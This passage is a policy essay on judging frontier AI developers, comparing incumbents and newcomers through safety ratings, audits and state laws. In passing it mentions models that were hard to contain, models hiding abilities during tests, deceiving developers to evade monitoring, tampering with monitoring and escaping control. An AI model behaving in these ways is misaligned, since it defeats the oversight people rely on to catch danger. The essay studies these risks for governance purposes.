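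Employees seem less confident in their companies' safety than the official ratings would suggest. In November 2026, Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). It said both companies had internal models that were much more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

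"Many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them, and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Still, employees have seen models that outsiders haven't. Their fears suggest that the models are risky, but their willingness to voice them may reflect well on the companies' culture, since any good culture includes people who raise an alarm. At AECL and Takata, though, managers dismissed concerns raised by staff or customers. OpenAI said in response to the report that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

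Anthropic announced its delay six days after the report, though Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. An inspector could ask what the employees had told their managers and when, and what the managers changed.

### Do incumbents get better ratings?

Two comparisons of the companies' safety practices cover both types of developer. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, such as testing, governance and openness. It converts the grades to a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). A December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues scored only published frameworks, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

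| Developer | Type | Index grade, July 2026 | Framework score, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Incumbent | C (2.01) | 20% |
| Meta | Incumbent | D+ (1.32) | 21% |
| Alibaba Cloud | Incumbent | D− (0.87) | No framework |
| Microsoft | Incumbent | Not graded | 18% |
| Amazon | Incumbent | Not graded | 18% |
| NVIDIA | Incumbent | Not graded | 16% |
| Naver | Incumbent | Not graded | 10% |
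| Anthropic | Newcomer | C+ (2.66) | 34% |
| OpenAI | Newcomer | C (2.28) | 33% |
| G42 | Newcomer | Not graded | 24% |
| Z.ai | Newcomer | D− (0.88) | No framework |
| xAI | Newcomer | F (0.65) | 16% |
| DeepSeek | Newcomer | F (0.47) | No framework |
| Mistral (France) | Newcomer | F (0.33) | No framework |
| Magic | Newcomer | Not graded | 11% |
| Cohere | Newcomer | Not graded | 8% |

Incumbents do slightly better in the index, with an average of 1.40 compared with 1.21. But three companies picked at random from the nine would average at least 1.40 about 36% of the time, so the difference could easily be luck. Among the five American companies, the newcomers score higher, at about 1.9 compared with 1.7. The newcomers also have the higher average framework score, at 21% compared with 17%.

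The spread of scores is more informative than the averages. In both comparisons, newcomers took the top two places and the bottom one. The incumbents' framework scores all lie between 10% and 21%, while the newcomers' run from 8% to 34%. A regulator who knows only that a developer is new can infer very little about its published safety practice, except that it might be unusually good or unusually bad. A company's founding purpose may matter more than its age, since Anthropic and OpenAI both began with safety as part of their stated purpose, but this is a guess based on two companies.

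Rankings can also change quickly. In the previous index, from December 2025, xAI ranked fourth and Meta ranked below both xAI and Z.ai (Fortune, 2025). By July 2026, Meta had risen to fourth and xAI had fallen to seventh, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). SpaceX had owned xAI for only about four months when the institute finished collecting evidence, too short a time to judge whether any of SpaceX's habits will carry over.

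### What the ratings measure

Both ratings mostly measure what companies publish, and neither measures harm avoided. The institute can't check most of the companies' statements, and it acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture. It also can't assess how much a company spends on protecting its models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this. Its rating could therefore miss one of the incumbents' main advantages or, in Microsoft's case, a weakness.

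Stelling and colleagues point out that a company will score too low if its practices are strong but its documents are short, and too high if it makes detailed promises and breaks them. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without the safety document it had promised in its framework.

The raters have interests as well. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its summary (2026) describes the index as a way to create "reputational pressure". Two of the index's 37 indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A careful company could decline to do either. SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and colleagues did their study, helped to write the framework of G42, which came third in that study.

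The two ratings agree on the top two companies but are not fully independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one of its six categories. They disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta. Meta's framework scored one point higher than Google's because it made more explicit commitments, while Google left itself more discretion. Another project, AI Lab Watch, which also considered research and other evidence, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%.

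Testing whether the ratings predict safety would require comparing them with later harm, adjusted for each company's number of users. OpenAI has far more users than most of its rivals, so the number of lawsuits against it is a poor measure of how risky its products are per user. The harms that worry people most may also be too rare for this comparison. Even with 25 years of data on car recalls, Rhee found only a weak link between ratings and safety.

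### The missing routines

Many critics of AI companies think the difference between old and new developers matters less than the fact that both lack the safety routines of airlines and nuclear plants. Those industries built their routines over decades, largely by investigating accidents. Their staff report small failures, auditors who don't answer to the project's managers check the work, and someone senior is responsible for risk.

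Stelling and colleagues found few such routines in AI companies' frameworks. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. None committed to a process for finding kinds of danger it had not already listed. In July 2026 the institute's reviewers found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests.

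Stelling and colleagues give several reasons why AI companies may not have time to learn as airlines did. Some accidents could be irreversible or affect the whole world, and a model's abilities may grow before anyone has built safeguards for them. A model might also hide dangerous abilities during tests, which no aircraft part does. And companies are under pressure to move faster than their rivals.

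Developers can reasonably reply that their industry is young, and Stelling and colleagues agree that low scores may be natural at this stage. Developers can add that a company may do more than it publishes, that a detailed promise can become useless when the technology changes every few months, and that if one careful company stops, less careful ones may take its place. They have started to build some of these routines, such as outside testing, written reports on each new model and Google's account of its training error.

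The industry's youth explains why the routines are missing, but it doesn't reduce the risk of working without them. Nor does it explain why companies ignore good practices that their competitors already follow. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best commitment in each category would score 54%, three times the median. Many of these commitments require no new science, especially in governance, where a company that copied the best existing practices would score 75%.

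The argument about competitors is harder to answer, because a company that pauses alone might achieve little. But if every company allows itself to relax whenever a rival does, one careless company can lower the standard for all of them. The argument also applies to a promise to pause, not to hiring an internal auditor, which costs little and would not give a competitor the lead.

The incumbents could find some of the missing routines within their own corporate groups. Google's parent company also owns Waymo, which publishes its rate of injury crashes per mile, and Amazon runs warehouses and delivery fleets where accidents hurt people. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to hire people from industries like these. An inspector could ask either type of company which employees came from safety-critical industries and which decisions those employees have changed since arriving.

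## Ways to decide who may build frontier AI

No American company needs a licence to train a frontier model, but the government already influences which models reach the public. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases without specifying its criteria. In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Without stated criteria, officials can easily rely on their opinion of the company.

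### Old firms, new firms, governments or nobody

The case for established firms is that they have the most to lose and can best afford security, testing and delay. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, came close to making this case when he left Google in 2023. He told The New York Times that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology, careful about what it released, until Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened its search business. Hinton was describing one company, not proposing that only established firms should build AI. His account also includes the main objection, that a firm with a reputation to protect may still become less careful when a competitor threatens its business.

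Anthropic is the best-known newcomer founded around safety. Its leaders have argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who worry about it should be at the frontier. Such a company can attract cautious researchers and show rivals that a precaution is affordable. The objection is that competition weakens good intentions. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* notes that within about two years all three leading companies, including Anthropic, had retreated from safety promises or found ways around them.

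The newcomers don't ask governments to rely on their intentions. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that no single lab should decide how fast AI advances. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving governments the power to block or deter dangerous releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. A rule can lock in a company's dominance and still protect the public, so the accusation is a reason to examine how the rule would burden small rivals, not to reject it.

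Others want governments to take part in building frontier AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between companies and allied governments, led by the United States. It would also let only developers who accept oversight train potentially risky systems, and deny others the chips they need. A public project could escape the commercial race and would have access to secret intelligence about threats. But public ownership did not make AECL's radiation machine safe, and a government may be reluctant to police itself. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the state's frontier AI law, excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. A public project would also have to hire somebody to do the work, as the US government hired DuPont, so officials would still have to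 judge firms.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody should build superhuman AI with anything like today's methods. They think developers don't know how to control such a system. If so, choosing the most reliable developer achieves nothing. Their position puts the burden of proof on the people who say a system is safe, as engineers usually prefer.

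The main objection to a halt is practical. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, argues that governments can't verify limits on AI development as they could with earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. A country that stopped might only let one that cheated take the lead. Researchers also need to build and test some systems to learn how to make them safe, so a halt would have to specify which experiments could continue.

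### Rules for the developer or for each model

Lawmakers have to decide what triggers rules for frontier AI. Most have chosen the computing power used to train a model, usually with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the trigger should instead be a characteristic of the company. As an illustration, they suggested covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI.

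One argument against a training-compute threshold is that compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending longer on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, although it was almost certainly below the threshold. A rule based directly on dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for them.

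Their other main argument is that some dangers come from how a developer operates rather than from any one model. A developer might let a spy steal a training method, fail to vet its staff, or quietly abolish an internal safety check. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, which regulators often supervise as whole firms because a failure in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product risky. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, and a drugmaker's later actions rarely make a drug that has already left the factory more dangerous. A chatbot can become more dangerous after release because its developer keeps changing it.

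*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published a month before Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, called general thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable". It warned that they could miss a small company with an influential model, such as DeepSeek, and catch huge firms that were only trying AI out. A threshold based on AI spending would exclude those huge firms but could still miss a company like DeepSeek. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to many firms behind the frontier. They are less worried that a developer would split itself up to stay under the limit, because courts and bank regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one.

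Other critics would change the trigger in different ways. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado wants regulators to regularly update a definition based on models' abilities. She cites a projection that more than 200 notable models will have passed 10^26 operations by 2030, though lawmakers meant to cover only a handful. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, the venture capital firm a16z prefers thresholds based on revenue, since small teams can build costly models. The firm has an interest in the outcome because it invests in such teams, and so does Ball, who has since become head of strategic futures at OpenAI, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026).

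Regulating a developer is different from trusting it. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, a developer that spent heavily would face more scrutiny even if it had a good record. The FDA's Precertification pilot also focused on whole firms, but it aimed to give good ones less scrutiny.

### What an auditor would see

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out how outsiders could examine a whole developer. They describe four levels of audit.

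| Level | What auditors see | What they test | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Whether the system has dangerous abilities and its safeguards work | Gaps between the documents and what staff do |
| 2 | Test logs, records of decisions, past incidents, and staff in several departments | Whether the company's own test results hold up, and whether the audited model is the one in use | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
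| 3 | Everything, including the models' inner workings, for years | Major decisions as the company makes them, and signs of secret training | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | The computer hardware too, with surprise inspections | Whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring | Methods of cheating that no expert has thought of |

The researchers recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the leading companies. They roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research, $1 million is 0.1% of the budget. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when they wrote. Level 4 is meant to be strong enough to verify a treaty, so if it became feasible, it would answer part of Koonin's objection.

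They want auditors to look at the whole company because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might examine the best-behaved model while staff use a riskier one internally. The company might loosen a filter the week after the audit. It might guard its public service well but leave the stored model easy to steal. Two parts that are safe alone may be dangerous together, which was the problem with Babcock & Wilcox's reactors.

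At level 1, auditors largely take the company's word for what they can't see, as Honda did with Takata. A level 2 audit would probably have exposed AECL, because auditors could have asked for its test plan and learned that it didn't have one. It might also have caught some of Takata's altered results, because the auditors would have repeated a sample of the tests. But level 2 auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

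Miles Brundage, the lead author, works for an institute that promotes this kind of auditing, and nobody has shown that it prevents accidents. The Nimrod's safety case also had outside reviewers. Auditors would face pressure to please the companies that paid them, so the researchers want developers to disclose financial ties and another body to audit the auditors. They also warn that findings can become misleading within days or weeks, so a yearly audit is better suited to things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release, than to the behaviour of a particular model.

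### What the law asks now

Three American states have frontier AI laws, and Maldonado reports that they now use the same thresholds. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the New York law, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audits.

| Law | Whom the main duties cover | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if their revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, and report critical incidents within 15 days |
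| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | Publish a safety framework, and report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | The same | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | Models trained with more than 10^25 operations, unless the developer shows they are less capable than the leading ones | Assess and reduce severe risks; signing the code is a voluntary way to show compliance |

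SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers and forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours. But ARI notes that no law yet requires a developer's precautions to be adequate.

These thresholds take account of a firm's size but not its past record. SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates along with its own, so a ten-person laboratory that belongs to a large retailer would face the full rules as soon as it trained a frontier model. An independent start-up with $400 million in revenue could train the same model and avoid most of them. In this respect California is stricter with established firms. The legislature accepted that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and said it might then need to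 pass another law.

The EU code comes closer to rewarding a track record. It lets a developer do less outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has been through a full assessment. This saves effort when the models really are alike. But the FDA let the Therac-25 onto the market because it resembled older machines, and the FAA did not make Boeing reassess the parts of the 737 that stayed the same in the MAX.

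The reporting rules could eventually give regulators a track record to use, though the rules in SB 53 will leave out many near misses. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count as a critical incident even if no one is hurt, but the theft of a model generally doesn't count until it has caused harm. Under a similar rule for reactors, the owner of Davis-Besse would not have had to report its stuck valve.

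The state laws also don't cover some of the harms that a firm's past might predict best. Brundage and colleagues found that the California and New York laws leave out harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, so they would not have required Meta to report on the problem one might have expected from its record with children.

The companies' own proposals differ mainly over whether the government could stop a release. Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse one. OpenAI's would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, to evaluate the most capable models before release, but CAISI could not block them. If it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Khan points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that CAISI's staffing would limit how well OpenAI's requirement worked. If CAISI could evaluate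 ten models a year and companies submitted fifteen, five would be released without evaluation, and officials would be tempted to skip the firms they trusted.

Lawfare reports that the executive branch is also considering a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind every frontier developer. The nuclear industry's INPO is an encouraging precedent, but AI developers compete for the same customers, which utilities rarely do, so the developers would have more reason to write rules that suit themselves.

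### Five questions for an applicant

The older cases suggest what an official could ask about a developer, whether or not it has a famous name.

1. Which part of this task is new to the firm? Babcock & Wilcox understood steel vessels better than it understood a leak from the top of a pressurizer.
2. Who inside can stop a release, and have they ever done it? Boeing's employees could withhold approval on the FAA's behalf, but some felt pressure not to.
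3. How did the firm handle its last bad news? AECL told a hospital that it knew of no other overdoses, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging.
4. Are the people who earned the record still there? Few of Boeing's staff had ever designed a crew capsule.
5. What have outsiders checked? Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's sepsis alarm before anyone outside the company had evaluated it.

The Fukushima accident also gives a reason to ask the third question. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the accident.

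Still, the questions come mostly from accidents, so they have the weakness Geddes found in studies of successful economies. Many firms that never hurt anyone might also have answered them badly. Inspectors can use the questions to decide where to look, but nobody should turn the answers into a score until someone has compared them with later harm.

### A famous applicant and a new one

Two invented companies, Carrow and Fernlight, want permission to train and release a frontier model. Carrow has run telephone networks for 70 years and is famous for keeping them working. Fernlight is a three-year-old start-up.

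| Question | Carrow | Fernlight |
|---|---|---|
| What is new to it? | Testing a model for dangerous abilities | Protecting something that a foreign government wants to steal |
| Who can stop a release? | The head of the AI division, who never has | The head of testing, who delayed one by five weeks against the chief executive's wishes |
| How did it handle its last bad news? | It explained a network failure to customers within days, but a warning about a faulty AI test took four months to reach the board | It told rivals about a hole in its filters within two days, but its first repair didn't work |
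| Are the same people there? | 4 of the 60 engineers behind its network record work on AI | The founder who designed its safety tests has left |
| What have outsiders checked? | Its networks, every year, but not its model | Its model, for three weeks, but not its security |

The answers suggest that Carrow's record is good evidence that it can guard a model but weak evidence that it can tell whether the model is safe to release. Bad news reaches the people who need it in Carrow's older business but often doesn't in its AI division. An official who went by reputation would still approve Carrow. Carrow should have outsiders test any model before release and give someone who doesn't run the AI division the power to stop the release.

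Fernlight has the better evidence on releases, because someone there has blocked one. But someone who stole the model could remove its safeguards, and Fernlight's careful testing would then protect nobody. Before it trains a model worth stealing, Fernlight should either pass a security audit or rent space in a data centre from a company like Carrow. It should also show that someone still understands the tests its departed founder designed.

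Both firms would prepare better answers the second time. Fernlight could stage a short delay to impress the official, and Carrow could move a few respected engineers into the AI division for the week of the inspection. The official should therefore ask for records made at the time and speak privately with current and former staff.

### How AI differs from reactors and aircraft

Frontier AI has no long accident statistics. With less direct evidence available, a firm's record in older technologies is in principle more valuable, but its relevance is also harder to check. There are too few firms and too few measured harms to tell yet whether firms with dependable networks or search engines have safer models. This shortage of data is a reason to use a record only as evidence of a specific skill that the firm demonstrably still has, such as guarding secrets.

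AI products also change within months, while the first 737 and the 737 MAX were half a century apart. Even a good record with the previous model is thus weaker evidence about the next one. This strengthens Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for judging the developer, provided the developer changes more slowly than its models. Some developers don't. In a company that doubles its staff every year, at most one employee in eight was there three years earlier. But a developer that releases four models a year gives an inspector eight release decisions to examine in two years. Rapid change therefore makes recent records more useful relative to old ones, which helps a newcomer that has behaved well.

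The most important difference is that airlines could learn from crashes, while an AI system that escaped control, or helped someone start a deadly pandemic, might do irreversible damage the first time. The fear of losing a good name would also be a weak deterrent against harm on that scale. These are reasons to study near misses and demand evidence of safety before release, rather than rely on reputation.

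The possibility of an irreversible disaster also makes the number of developers matter as much as their quality. If each developer independently had a 1% chance a year of causing such a disaster, one developer would have about a 10% chance over ten years. Five would together have about a 5% chance in a single year. When Starliner failed, NASA could use a second capsule to bring the astronauts home because they were still alive. A second AI developer would likewise be a useful backup after a failure that people could recover from, but it would mostly add another chance of an irreversible one.
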